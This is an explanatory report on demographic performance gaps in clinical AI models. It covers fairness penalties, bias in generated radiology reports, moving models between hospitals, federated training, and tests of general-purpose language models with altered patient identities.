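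UHN reports that this network was more accurate and fairer than the other models. In a post, the author writes that some models that treated the record as one continuous text tended to predict the largest racial group. The author attributes the difference to how well each design matches the record's structure.

Another possible reason is how much text each model can process. Several years of notes are far longer than 512 tokens, so a transformer limited to that length could miss the only mention of a patient's origins. Giving both types of model the same short extracts would show whether the model's structure helps by itself.

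A hierarchical design does not guarantee equal error rates. In *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models*, Shivanna, Spannaus and colleagues (2026) trained a different type of hierarchical network on 3.5 million pathology reports to identify where in the body a cancer began. The true positive rate differed between racial groups by about 52 percentage points, averaged over 70 cancer sites. Much of this gap may be due to chance, because the smallest group had only about 1,100 test reports, or about 16 per site. The team then removed the 12 features most important for predicting both race and cancer site. Accuracy fell by 0.07%, and the gaps hardly changed.

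### A penalty for unequal error rates

The Toronto team's penalty was modelled on equalized odds, the standard that asks for equal true and false positive rates across groups. Neither account gives its formula, but Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, set out the general form of such methods:

$$\min_\theta \; L(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta)$$

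Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $L$ is its ordinary prediction error, and $R$ measures how far it is from the fairness standard. The developer chooses $\lambda$, which sets how much fairness counts. One of the penalties they used for equalized odds is, in simplified form,

$$R = \sum_k \left[(\bar{p}_{k,1} - \bar{p}_1)^2 + (\bar{p}_{k,0} - \bar{p}_0)^2\right]$$

where $\bar{p}_{k,1}$ is the average predicted risk for patients in group $k$ who have the outcome, and $\bar{p}_1$ is the average for all patients who have it. The terms with 0 are the same averages for patients without the outcome. The formula uses average risks because true and false positive rates jump whenever a patient crosses the threshold, and training needs a measure that changes smoothly.

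The equalized odds penalty must be modified for a model that predicts race. Equalized odds compares patients from different groups who have the same true outcome, but when the outcome is race, all patients with the same outcome belong to the same group. The natural alternative is to compare how often the model identifies each group correctly.

In an invented example with 900 White and 100 Black patients, $R$ is the squared difference between these two rates, and training has to choose between two versions of a model:

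| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| White patients identified correctly | 855 (95%) | 765 (85%) |
| Black patients identified correctly | 60 (60%) | 80 (80%) |
| Share of all patients misidentified, $L$ | 0.085 | 0.155 |
| Penalty, $R$ | 0.1225 | 0.0025 |
| Total when $\lambda = 0.2$ | 0.110 | 0.156 |
| Total when $\lambda = 1$ | 0.208 | 0.158 |

Training favours the version with the lower total, which is A when $\lambda$ is 0.2 and B when $\lambda$ is 1. Version B identifies 20 more Black patients correctly but 90 fewer White patients, so overall accuracy drops from 91.5% to 84.5%. The drop is large because the penalty gives both groups equal weight regardless of size, whereas overall accuracy gives every patient equal weight.

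In the Toronto study, the penalty substantially narrowed the gaps in some transformers, especially those that started with severe gaps. In other models, it lowered accuracy or made training unstable. Even where the gap between racial groups narrowed, differences remained between smaller groups defined by race, sex and age together.

Pfohl and colleagues tested such penalties on 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient characteristic, mostly using coded data instead of notes. As they increased the weight on equalized odds, performance fell for all groups, with few exceptions. This may be partly because a model that gives everyone the same risk has a penalty of zero, so a high $\lambda$ pushes the model towards predictions with little information.

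The results also depended on the type of penalty. In a readmission model for Stanford's hospitals, a heavy penalty was meant to equalise predictions for men and women who were readmitted, but it slightly widened the difference between them. A different penalty, which favoured similar predictions across racial groups whether or not patients were readmitted, raised the AUC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69.

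Penalties have worked better in some models that use images. In *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (2025), fine-tuning to reduce racial differences cut the gap from 4.36% to 1.74%.

### Documentation and group size

UHN reports that many of the gaps in the Toronto study were linked to how health care providers wrote their notes. According to the author's post, unequal group sizes alone could not explain the gaps, which also varied with what clinicians recorded, how explicitly they recorded it, and for which patients.

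This is plausible, but the link is partly built into the task, because a model can predict race only if the notes contain clues to it. If doctors mention family origins more often for Asian patients than for White patients, the model will identify Asian patients more easily, even if there are few of them. Predicting readmission depends on other information, so the finding does not show that documentation causes the gaps in readmission models. Adam's group suspected that Black patients' notes were missing descriptions of skin damage, and such omissions would be more relevant to predicting readmission.

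In the 2025 Ontario study, a quarter of clinics had recorded an occupation for fewer than 8% of the sampled patients, while another quarter had recorded one for more than 68%. Differences between clinics accounted for about 31% of the variation in whether records included details such as occupation, birthplace and education. Abulibdeh and colleagues could not include race in this analysis because so few records included it. Still, the training site could matter partly because some clinics' notes contain much more social information for a model to learn from than other clinics' notes do.

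### Gaps in generated X-ray reports

Models that write text need different measures, because two reports can describe the same illness in different words. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in AI-Based Medical Text Generation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers three tasks: writing a report from a chest X-ray, summarising a radiologist's report, and summarising research papers. The first two used about 102,000 training cases and 1,341 test cases from the Boston hospital whose records make up MIMIC. The team compared men with women, Black patients with White patients, and patients under 65 with older ones.

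They used two kinds of score. ROUGE measures how much of the wording of the human-written text also appears in the model's text. CheXpert scores measure how well the model's text matches the original on 14 labels, including pneumonia and an enlarged heart. The groups with the higher scores were:

| | ROUGE | CheXpert, in 15 of 18 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women | Women |
| Race | Black patients | White patients |
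| Age | Under 65 | 65 and over |

As with diagnosis codes, which racial and age groups score higher depends on the measure. CheXpert scores probably matter more for patients' safety, because a report can repeat most of a radiologist's words and still leave out the disease.

Chen and colleagues looked for causes and found that ROUGE tended to be lower when the original text was longer (correlation −0.21), while CheXpert scores tended to be higher when the text mentioned more findings (0.26). Both correlations are weak, each accounting for less than 7% of the variation between cases. Older patients' texts were also only slightly longer than younger patients' (62.9 words against 60.2) and had slightly more findings (5.13 against 5.01), so these factors probably explain little of the age gap.

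The team also suggests that groups with more training cases do better, but the evidence for this is mixed. They write that older patients supplied 45% of the cases, but their table lists 55,902 older and 46,336 younger patients, which makes older patients the majority. To test the effect of group size, they increased the number of male cases to match the number of female cases, and the gap remained. But men already made up 49% of the data, so this increased male cases by only about 3%. Increasing the number of Black patients, who made up 19% of the data compared with 63% for White patients, would have been a stronger test.

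Later work on the same X-ray collection also suggests that a group's size does not alone determine how well models perform for it. In *FairLLaVA*, Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026) report that several models that process both images and text did worse for White patients, the largest group.

### Training on the hardest cases

To narrow the gaps, Chen's team changed which cases the model learns from:

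1. The model processes a batch of cases. For each one, the training procedure calculates the ordinary error $L_{\text{CE}}$, which is high when the model finds the correct text improbable.
2. The model also scores several ready-made texts for the same case, which the team has sorted from best to worst using ROUGE and CheXpert. The ranking error $L_{\text{rank}}$ is high when the model doesn't prefer the better texts.
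3. The procedure selects the cases with the highest total error and adjusts the model using only those.

With $C_i$ for the $i$-th best of $n$ texts, $s$ for the model's score and $\Delta_i$ for the minimum lead that the better text should have, the ranking error is

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \max\left(0,\; \Delta_i - s(C_i) + s(C_{i+1})\right)$$

The method gives more weight to difficult cases, and its equations contain no information about race, sex or age, although the paper describes it as favouring underserved groups. This could be useful where records do not state race, as in Ontario, but developers would still need that information to check the result. The method will help a group only if many of that group's cases are among the hardest. It may also give extra weight to cases in which the original report is wrong, because those are also hard to predict.

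The average gap fell by 35.27%, while overall quality typically changed by less than 2%. The method also narrowed gaps when Llama 2, a general-purpose model with 13 billion parameters, summarised research papers. Before the change, 16 of 18 comparisons between combined groups, such as Black men and White women, showed significant differences, but most did not afterwards.

The 35% figure is hard to interpret because the paper defines the gap in two ways. One definition subtracts the lowest group's score from the highest group's score. The other pairs individual cases from two groups and averages the absolute differences between their scores. Under the second definition, a gap can exist even if the group averages are equal. For example, if each group has one report that scores 20 and one that scores 80, and each low score is paired with a high one, the gap is 60. A reduction in this figure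 could mean only that report quality varied less from patient to patient.

Bhosale and colleagues criticise the method's computing cost, because it requires ranked texts for the whole training set. They also warn that a model can have small gaps because it is poor for everyone. They therefore combine overall quality $M$ and the gap between the best and worst groups, $\Delta M$, in one score:

$$\text{ES} = \frac{M}{1 + \Delta M}$$

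However, this score depends on the scale of the measure. With results written as fractions, a model with a quality of 0.40 and a gap of 0.05 scores 0.38, while a model with a quality of 0.35 and no gap scores 0.35. With the same results written as percentages, the first model scores 6.7 and the second scores 35. Reporting quality and the gap separately avoids this problem.

FairLLaVA is a training method that, much like adversarial debiasing, penalises information about age, sex and race in the model's internal representations. The FairLLaVA paper reports that the method narrowed gaps between groups in generated X-ray reports and in answers to questions about skin images.

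### Giving some patients more weight

A simpler approach gives more weight in training to patients from groups that are underrepresented in the data. *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care* (Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An, 2026) weights each racial group by its share of a target population divided by its share of the training data. It also adds variables that mark missing information, because what is missing from a record can differ between groups.

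The study used coded records instead of clinical notes, and its model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, not a language model. The main data set covered 101,766 hospital stays of patients with diabetes at 130 American hospitals. A second test used synthetic Medicare claims, which imitate real insurance records. Both tasks were to predict 30-day readmission:

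| | Diabetes, ordinary | Diabetes, adjusted | Medicare, ordinary | Medicare, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.648 | 0.640 | 0.798 | 0.796 |
| Largest racial difference in share flagged | 0.206 | 0.124 | 0.693 | 0.730 |
| Lowest true positive rate divided by highest | 0.444 | 0.291 | 0.656 | 0.625 |

In the diabetes data, the adjusted model flagged more similar shares of each racial group, but the true positive rates became less equal. This worsening could be chance, since the 95% intervals for the ratio overlap (0.22 to 0.69 before the adjustment and 0.10 to 0.55 after). On the Medicare claims, neither fairness measure improved. Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An changed the weights and added the missing-data variables at the same time, so their effects can't be separated.

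The ordinary diabetes model's AUC ranged from 0.63 to 0.78 across racial groups, although the estimates for the smaller groups were imprecise. Its training records came from 130 hospitals, so training on a single hospital's records cannot explain that range.

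## Moving a model to another hospital: does the training site cause the gaps?

Performance gaps appear even in models trained on many hospitals' records, so single-site training cannot be their only cause, though it could widen them. Some tests on intensive care data come close to showing whether it does, but they use measurements and coded events instead of notes. Researchers who have moved clinical language models between hospitals have mostly reported only average accuracy.

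### What a direct test needs

As described for NYUTron, a direct test compares two versions of a model, one trained on a single hospital's notes and one on several hospitals' notes. The effect of the training site on the gap between groups $a$ and $b$ is then

$$D = \left(\text{AUC}_a^{\text{one}} - \text{AUC}_b^{\text{one}}\right) - \left(\text{AUC}_a^{\text{several}} - \text{AUC}_b^{\text{several}}\right)$$

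In an invented example, a model trained on one hospital's records has an AUC of 0.80 for younger patients and 0.68 for older ones. A model trained on records from several hospitals has AUCs of 0.81 and 0.72. The gap falls from 12 points to 9, so training on one hospital's records accounts for 3 points, and the other 9 need a different explanation.

Both versions need to be tested on the same patients because case mix affects AUC. If older patients are harder to rank, both versions will have a lower AUC for them, and most of that effect cancels out in $D$.

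The total amount of training data must also be equal, and it was not in the pretraining for the Manhattan and Brooklyn experiment. The number of patients from each group matters too, because notes from several hospitals might include more Black patients than the same number of notes from one, which could narrow a gap by itself. Researchers could run the test once with each group's natural share and once with equal shares.

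Testing at the hospital that supplied the single-site notes shows whether single-site training causes a gap there, while testing at a hospital that supplied no training notes shows whether the gap widens when the model moves. Researchers should also repeat the comparison with each hospital as the single site, because any one of them may be unusual.

The test would have to be large. Suppose each group has 2,000 test notes, 300 of them followed by readmission, and the two models' AUCs correlate at 0.8 because the models are tested on the same patients. Hanley and McNeil's formula then gives a 95% margin of error of about 3 points for $D$. No published test on clinical notes appears to meet all these conditions.

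### Mortality models moved between ten hospitals

The closest large test, *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models* (Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara, 2022), used structured data from 70,126 intensive care stays at 179 American hospitals in the eICU database. A logistic regression predicted death in hospital from 14 items recorded in the first 24 hours. The items did not include race, and were 12 measurements such as blood pressure and temperature, the patient's age, and whether the stay was for planned surgery.

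For transfers between individual hospitals, the team used only the ten with the most stays. They drew 1,631 stays from each hospital, trained a model on one hospital's sample and tested it at the others, repeating this with 100 random samples. They then grouped all the hospitals into four regions, drew 5,000 stays from each and moved models between regions. The median results were:

| | Between hospitals | Between regions |
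|---|---|---|
| Stays sampled per site | 1,631 | 5,000 |
| AUC at the new site | 0.801 | 0.804 |
| Change in AUC from the training site | −0.018 | −0.001 |
| Calibration slope at the new site | 0.853 | 0.968 |
| Racial difference in false negative rate | 9.3 points | 4.0 points |
| Racial difference in calibration slope | 0.159 | 0.104 |

A calibration slope of 1 is ideal. A lower slope means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks set too high and low risks too low.

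The change in AUC varied widely between hospitals, from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 3.2 in the middle half of transfers. Models trained at the hospital with the most stays, where relatively few patients died, lost a median of 8.7 points. Case mix may explain part of this variation, because each transfer compares AUCs from different patients. The AUC at the training hospital is also imprecise because it is based on a tenth of the sample, about 163 stays, which would include only about 6 to 15 deaths at typical mortality rates.

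To measure racial gaps, Singh and colleagues combined Black, Hispanic and Asian patients into one group and compared them with everyone else. The false negative rate, the share of deaths the model failed to flag, typically differed by 9.3 percentage points between the two groups, and by 4.6 to 16.8 points in the middle half of transfers. The gap disadvantaged minority patients in some transfers and the majority in others.

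Chance could account for much of this. Suppose 7% of the 1,631 patients die and a fifth of all patients belong to the minority group. The false negative rates would then be based on about 23 deaths in the minority group and 91 in the majority. If the model missed 30% of deaths in both groups, the measured rates would still typically differ by about 7 points. With 5,000 stays, the typical difference would be about 4 points, almost exactly the gap the team found between regions.

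Singh and colleagues conclude that pooling hospitals by region does not remove the racial disparities. They give two examples of models transferred to the West. The disadvantage for minority patients was 6.4 points with a Midwestern model and 8.1 points with a Northeastern one, but both 95% intervals include zero. Their significance test also treats the repeated random samples as independent evidence, although the samples draw on the same patients.

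The typical racial gap fell by more than half with pooling. But pooling also tripled the sample size, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from adding hospitals and how much from adding patients. When a model was moved, the gap in false negative rates changed by between −33% and 65% relative to the gap in the training region, so moving a model did not consistently make it less fair. Changes in AUC were a poor guide to changes in the racial gap, which is a good reason to check error rates by group at each new hospital.

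The team looked for causes using Fast Causal Inference, an algorithm that tests which variables remain related after accounting for others and draws possible causal links from the results. The hospital was directly linked to patients' age and race, three of the six vital signs and three of the six laboratory measurements. Race was directly linked to nine of the model's inputs, four of which also varied between hospitals.

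Singh and colleagues infer from a causal graph that the relationship between a patient's measurements and the risk of death differs by race and hospital, so a pattern learned at one hospital may not suit every group at another. They treat race partly as a stand-in for social causes, such as unequal access to specialised care. This is plausible, but the graph describes the patients' data, not the model's errors. The overall difference between two hospitals' data correlated only weakly with the loss of accuracy from moving a model between them.

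### Why a fair model can become unfair elsewhere

A model with equal error rates at one hospital can have unequal ones at another, even if nobody changes the model. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, describe the conditions under which fairness carries over. For equalized odds, the condition is

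$$V \perp S \mid Y, A$$

Here $V$ is the information the model uses, $S$ is the site, $Y$ is the true outcome, $A$ is the patient's group, and $\perp$ means "is independent of". Records of patients in the same group with the same outcome must therefore look alike at both sites.

This condition is sufficient because a group's true positive rate depends only on the records of its patients who have the outcome. If those records look the same at the new hospital, the model flags the same share of those patients. The same reasoning applies to the false positive rate and the AUC within each group. The new hospital can have more older patients, or more readmissions among them, without affecting these measures.

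In an invented example, a model flags patients as likely to return if their notes mention that they live alone. At the first hospital, staff record this for 80% of returning patients in every age group, so the true positive rate is 80%. At the second hospital, a separate social work file holds this information for older patients. Only 40% of the notes on older returning patients mention it, so their true positive rate falls to 40%. Adding notes from the second hospital to the training data could help the model learn other warning signs.

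Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to identify skin conditions from photographs, using 12,024 cases from 17 sites in two American states, then tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. Accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 points in the United States but by up to 12.86 points in Colombia, even though the training data came from many sites. The Colombian patients were somewhat older and had a different mix of skin conditions, and the photographs also differed.

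Their second example used health records from a single hospital, Beth Israel in Boston. The model predicted whether a patient would spend more than three days in intensive care. The team trained it on records from the medical, surgical and trauma units and tested it in the two cardiac units. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both settings, but patients aged 45 to 64 went from a disadvantage in the training units to an advantage in the cardiac units. The gap between men and women rose from 1 point to 2.7.

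The team also adjusted the model's predictions to satisfy equalized odds by age in the general units. This reduced the accuracy gap there from 7 points to 0.8, but in the cardiac units the gap reached 11.4 points. A fairness correction fitted to one department's patients can therefore make a model less fair in another department of the same hospital. Patients' ages, illnesses and treatments differed between the units. The team recommends collecting data early from the places where a model will be used, so that developers can check for such differences.

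### Language models at new hospitals

In *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models*, Deng, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a general-purpose Mistral model with 24 billion parameters on records from a sleep clinic at Bern's university hospital to identify six kinds of condition, including diabetes, high blood pressure and stroke. Its macro-F1 was 0.92 on 250 Bern records and, without further training, 0.88 on 250 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV. The drop came mainly from lower recall.

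The move from Bern to Boston changed the language of the notes from German to English, as well as the hospital. The labelling method also changed. Physicians had labelled the Bern records by reading them, while the Boston labels came from diagnosis codes. A code can be based on documents other than the discharge summary, so the model may have lost points for missing conditions that the summary did not mention. Local habits could also matter, since Bern doctors often list a patient's risk factors together in one section, especially after a stroke, instead of as separate diagnoses. A loss of 4 points is small given these changes. Deng and colleagues do not report results by age, race or sex.

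A cardiac surgery model did not perform significantly worse at other hospitals in the health system where it was trained. Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Automating surgical procedure extraction for society of surgeons adult cardiac surgery registry*, fine-tuned a clinical BERT model on operation reports from the Cleveland Clinic's main campus to identify which procedures the surgeons performed. For common procedures, its F1 score was 0.886 at the main campus, 0.887 at Hillcrest hospital and 0.924 at Fairview hospital.

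Black patients made up 6.6% of surgical patients at the main campus, 12.7% at Hillcrest and 10.7% at Fairview. Average accuracy held up at the two new hospitals despite their larger share of Black patients, but the paper does not report accuracy by race or age.

Two features of the test made a successful transfer more likely. The satellite hospitals performed relatively more bypass operations, which the model recognised well, and fewer of some harder procedures. The team also excluded procedures recorded in under 5% of operations from the transfer test because there were too few cases. The model's average F1 score across all procedures this rare was only 0.30.

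Both studies tested whether a model could find information that the notes often state outright. Predicting readmission or death depends on weaker clues, which may vary more between hospitals and patient groups.

*Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) reports group results for two collections of clinical text, MIMIC-IV and PH. In PH, one model flagged Hispanic patients 12 percentage points less often than non-Hispanic patients, while a fine-tuned Llama model flagged them 2 points less often. In MIMIC-IV, Asian patients had the worst results, with an AUC of 50% for the same model that had the 12-point gap in PH. The disadvantaged group differed between the collections, but so did the patients and records, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the training site.

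### Training on several hospitals' records

Hospitals can train a shared model without pooling their patients' records. In federated training, the records stay where they are and only the model's parameters travel. The most common method works as follows:

1. A central server sends the same model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records for a while.
3. The hospitals send their updated parameters back to the server.
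4. The server averages them, usually giving hospitals with more records more weight, and sends out the result for the next round.

With $\theta_k$ for the parameters from hospital $k$, $n_k$ for its number of training records and $n$ for the total, the average is

$$\theta = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\theta_k$$

A small hospital therefore has little influence on the shared model, much as Hospital 4 had in ClinicLLM's global fine-tuning.

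Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, compared local, pooled and federated training on 122,251 intensive care stays from the University of Chicago, Northwestern Medicine and Beth Israel in Boston. Their model has a design used for language models, but its "words" are coded events such as a test result or a drug dose. It learns to predict the next event. A simple classifier then uses its internal representation of the first 24 hours to predict 12 outcomes, including death and the use of a ventilator. The average AUCs were:

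| Training records | Tested in Chicago | Tested at Northwestern | Tested in Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 0.801 | 0.796 | 0.781 |
| Northwestern | 0.776 | 0.809 | 0.790 |
| Boston | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.821 |
| All three, pooled | 0.805 | 0.818 | 0.824 |

The model's AUC fell by 2.5 points on average when it was moved to another hospital. The AUC of a conventional model that combined many decision trees fell by 7.9 points. Pooling all three sites' records raised the AUC by less than a point at each site compared with local training, even though the pooled model had far more data. In a separate comparison with shorter training, federated models scored 1 to 2.4 points below the pooled model and were no better overall than local ones. Multi-site training helped most where local records were scarce. Local models generally caught up after about 3,000 training examples, slightly fewer than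 ClinicLLM had from Hospital 4.

Burkhart and colleagues do not report AUCs by patient group in the main text, but the sites' populations allow a rough estimate. Black patients made up 55% of the Chicago group and only 7% of the Boston group. In Chicago, the Boston model's AUC was 1.7 points below the local model's. If Black patients alone had accounted for that loss, their AUC would have fallen by very roughly 3 points. A much larger loss for Black patients would probably have lowered the overall Chicago AUC more, unless White patients did better with the Boston model. The estimate is loose because the overall AUC is not a simple average of the groups' AUCs.

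The intensive care study by Tan and colleagues came closer to holding the amount of data equal. It compared models trained on 1,000 local patients plus 1,000 from another hospital with control models trained on 2,000 local patients. The extra local patients usually improved accuracy, but adding patients from one of the other hospitals often improved it more. This is only weak evidence that mixed data are better, because each hospital had 11 outside sources and one local control, so the best outside source would often beat the control by chance. At one hospital, even adding more local patients lowered accuracy for some racial groups.

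Tan and colleagues also repeated the experiment within Beth Israel, treating emergency, urgent and planned admissions as separate sources. For emergency patients, adding more emergency records raised accuracy by 0.8 points for White patients and lowered it by 1 point for Black patients. Adding urgent admission records lowered accuracy by 2.1 points for Black patients. The largest drop, 4.2 points, was for Black patients with urgent admissions, but the data included only 17 of them. The choice of training patients can therefore change racial differences in accuracy even within one hospital.

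Recalibrating the predictions after training did not reliably solve the problem. The team adjusted predicted risks to match observed outcomes in a separate set of 200 patients. With the worst choice of added hospital, recalibration turned a 3.4% loss of accuracy for White patients into a 1.2% gain, but the loss grew from 4.1% to 5.9% for Black patients and from 3.4% to 13% for patients in the "other" category. A correction fitted to a small, mostly White set of patients can easily work better for White patients than for others.

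Research on medical images also suggests caution about combining data from different hospitals. In *When More is Less* (2023), adding a second dataset lowered accuracy in the worst-performing group of cases 43% of the time, even though the added data came from the site used for testing. The paper attributes such losses to misleading correlations. For example, if one hospital has more cases of a disease, a model can learn to recognise images from that hospital and predict the disease more often for them. A language model could do the same by recognising a hospital's note templates.

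Some federated studies measure fairness directly. *FairFedMed* (2025) compares methods for medical images and reports AUCs by race, language, ethnicity and gender. *Toward Fair Federated Learning under Demographic Disparities and Data Imbalance* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines a fairness penalty with extra sampling of underrepresented groups, and reports fairer results on clinical datasets with competitive accuracy. A limited search found no 2025 or 2026 study that used federated training on clinical notes and reported results by patient group.

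### Why training data come from so few places

A direct test needs notes from several hospitals. Privacy concerns keep most notes out of researchers' reach, and a growing risk of data breaches adds to those concerns. Free text makes this harder because names and other identifying details can appear anywhere in a note. Hospitals also record the same event in different ways. Before Burkhart and colleagues could train a model across three health systems, clinical experts had to map each system's records to a common format.

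The same project shows why so many researchers use MIMIC. Approved researchers can download the Boston data, while the Chicago and Northwestern records are available for federated analysis.

Training data other than clinical notes are also geographically concentrated. Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz (2020), in *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data*, summarise their *JAMA* study of 74 papers that used American patients' data to train diagnostic algorithms, mostly for medical images. In 56 of the papers, the team could identify where at least one group of patients came from. California appeared in 22 papers, Massachusetts in 15 and New York in 14, while 34 states did not appear. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, 71% of the papers with a known location used data from at least one of those three states, and about 60% used data only from those states.

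Kaushal and colleagues warn that diet, environment, income and many other factors vary by region, so algorithms trained in these states may not suit patients elsewhere. They counted where the data came from but did not measure accuracy by group. Their count also does not show how many algorithms relied on a single hospital, since several California hospitals could supply data for the same project.

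*Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (2026) covers 171 studies with 209,772 patients. Only seven of them, with 2,031 patients in total, combined patients from several countries, and none drew patients from a low-income country.

Researchers would need both better access to records and better reporting of patients' characteristics. *Gender and racial bias unveiled* (2025) reviewed 390 clinical AI studies and found that only 16% of the models used openly accessible data. About 84% of the studies worldwide, and 44% of those from the United States, did not report the ethnic composition of their data.

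## General-purpose models that were not trained on one hospital

General-purpose models learn mainly from web pages, books and other text from many sources, so no single hospital's patients or writing habits dominate their training. If these models also work less well for some patients, such gaps can arise without training on one hospital's records. In one large set of real records, the models show a gap by age, while differences by race are small or inconsistent. Much of the other research instead measures knowledge on written test questions or changes in advice when the patient's stated identity changes.

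### Test questions from 26 departments

*A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) contains the widest comparison by department. The team wrote 2,069 questions, mostly in Chinese, about invented patients. The questions cover 26 departments and 11 patient populations, such as newborns, pregnant women, older people and patients with chronic kidney disease. They test 17 safety criteria, such as avoiding lethal drug interactions, and 13 effectiveness criteria, such as diagnosing common diseases. Thirty-two specialists revised the questions and set the standard for a good answer. In 22 of the departments, one specialist did this alone.

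DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose model that was also one of the six models under test, scored the answers. Some criteria are all-or-nothing, while others allow partial credit. A department's score is the weighted average

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $s_j$ is the score for question $j$, from 0 to 1, and $w_j$ is a weight from 1 to 5 for how serious an error would be.

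In tests in May and June 2025, the six models averaged 54.7% for safety and 62.3% for effectiveness. Scores were 13.3% lower on high-risk questions than on others. The best model, MedGPT, scored 91.2% for safety and 86.1% for effectiveness. It is a medical model made by Medlinker, a Beijing company that employs several of the authors, including the first.

No model was best in every department. DeepSeek-R1 had lower safety scores in obstetrics and psychiatry than in some surgical departments, but did relatively well for newborns. OpenAI's o3 was less effective in infectious diseases. Wang and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models are riskier in specialised departments and for vulnerable patients. They chart the scores by department and population but do not say which department or population was worst overall.

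The preprint by Wang and colleagues lists scores for each criterion, some of which relate to particular departments or patients:

| Criterion | MedGPT | DeepSeek-R1 | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing common diseases | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Assessing suicide risk | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| High-risk medicines for children | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
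| Setting priorities among several illnesses | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.34 |

Every model did worse at assessing suicide risk than at diagnosing common diseases, which fits DeepSeek-R1's low safety score in psychiatry. The models did no worse on patients with several illnesses, a group for whom the New York readmission models did poorly. But the criterion for these patients allows partial credit, while the other three are all-or-nothing, so its scores will tend to be higher. Claude's scores are so low that something besides medical knowledge, such as the format of its answers, may have contributed.

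The scores for children's medicines are all multiples of one fifteenth, as they would be with five questions, each answered three times. Even whole departments average only about 80 questions each. If scores for single questions have a standard deviation of 0.4, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two departments is about 12 points.

Departments also differ in how hard their questions are, just as hospital departments differ in case mix. Suppose a model scores 0.60 on ordinary questions, which have a weight of 3, and 0.50 on high-risk questions, which have a weight of 5. Its overall score will be 0.57 in a department where a fifth of the questions are high-risk and 0.53 in one where three-fifths are, even though its score on each type of question is the same in both departments.

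Scores also depend on which model assigns them. When Wang and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4.1 as the scorer, the ranking of the six models stayed the same, but the two scorers' results differed by 0.23 on average. Wang and colleagues call this difference small, although the scale only runs from 0 to 1.

The benchmark's written questions include the facts needed for an answer, while real patient notes can be long, repetitive or incomplete, and may leave out more for some patients than for others. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a general-purpose model would have a gap like NYUTron's 22 points between neurology and internal medicine.

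### Changing the patient's identity in emergency cases

Omar, Soffer and colleagues ran a much larger test, in which half the cases were real, and published it in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025 as *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*. According to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, an account from Mount Sinai, the New York health system where the team works, the researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases. They repeated each case with 32 patient backgrounds and kept the clinical details the same. The models produced more than 1.7 million outputs, or about six per model for each version of a case.

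TechTarget's *Understanding GenAI's sociodemographic bias in healthcare* adds that 500 of the cases were real and 500 invented, and that the 32 versions consisted of 31 identities and a control. The models changed their advice in several ways:

- They sent patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often.
- They recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as clinically indicated.
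- They recommended advanced tests such as CT or MRI scans more often for patients labelled as having a high income. For those with low or middle incomes, they more often advised basic tests or none.

These accounts give the size of the effect only for the mental health result, and only as a ratio, which does not show how many patients would be affected. For example, if 2% of patients needed a mental health assessment, the models would recommend one for 12% to 14%.

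Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) describes two comparisons. The first compared each model's answers to cases that labelled the patient's identity with its answer to a control case that did not, which isolates the effect of the label. The second compared the answers with a baseline derived from physicians' judgements, which helps to show whether a label moves the advice towards appropriate care or away from it. For example, if a model ordered too few scans in the control case, a label that led it to order more could bring its advice closer to the physicians'.

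The changes appeared in all nine models and remained after correction for multiple tests, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026). This is good evidence that a model can treat stated identities differently even when it was not trained on one hospital's notes. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that some prompts reduced the bias but did not remove it.

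Like the van Aken group's test with altered Boston notes, this test measures changes in advice, not accuracy for each group. Omar and colleagues presented the same case with many different patient identities, so the results don't show how well the models would do with the records of actual Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ patients.

In later tests, the effect of patient demographics on models' recommendations varied in size and direction. In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026), which used 100 invented cases and 12 models, the mental health referral rate was 12.2 points lower for one group. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (May 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 705 dental X-rays with different race and sex labels. All three models changed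 some recommendations, but the largest effect was less than 6% of the gap between neighbouring categories on the rating scale. Compared with patients labelled as White, Claude gave a slightly worse outlook for those labelled as Black and a slightly better one for those labelled as Asian.

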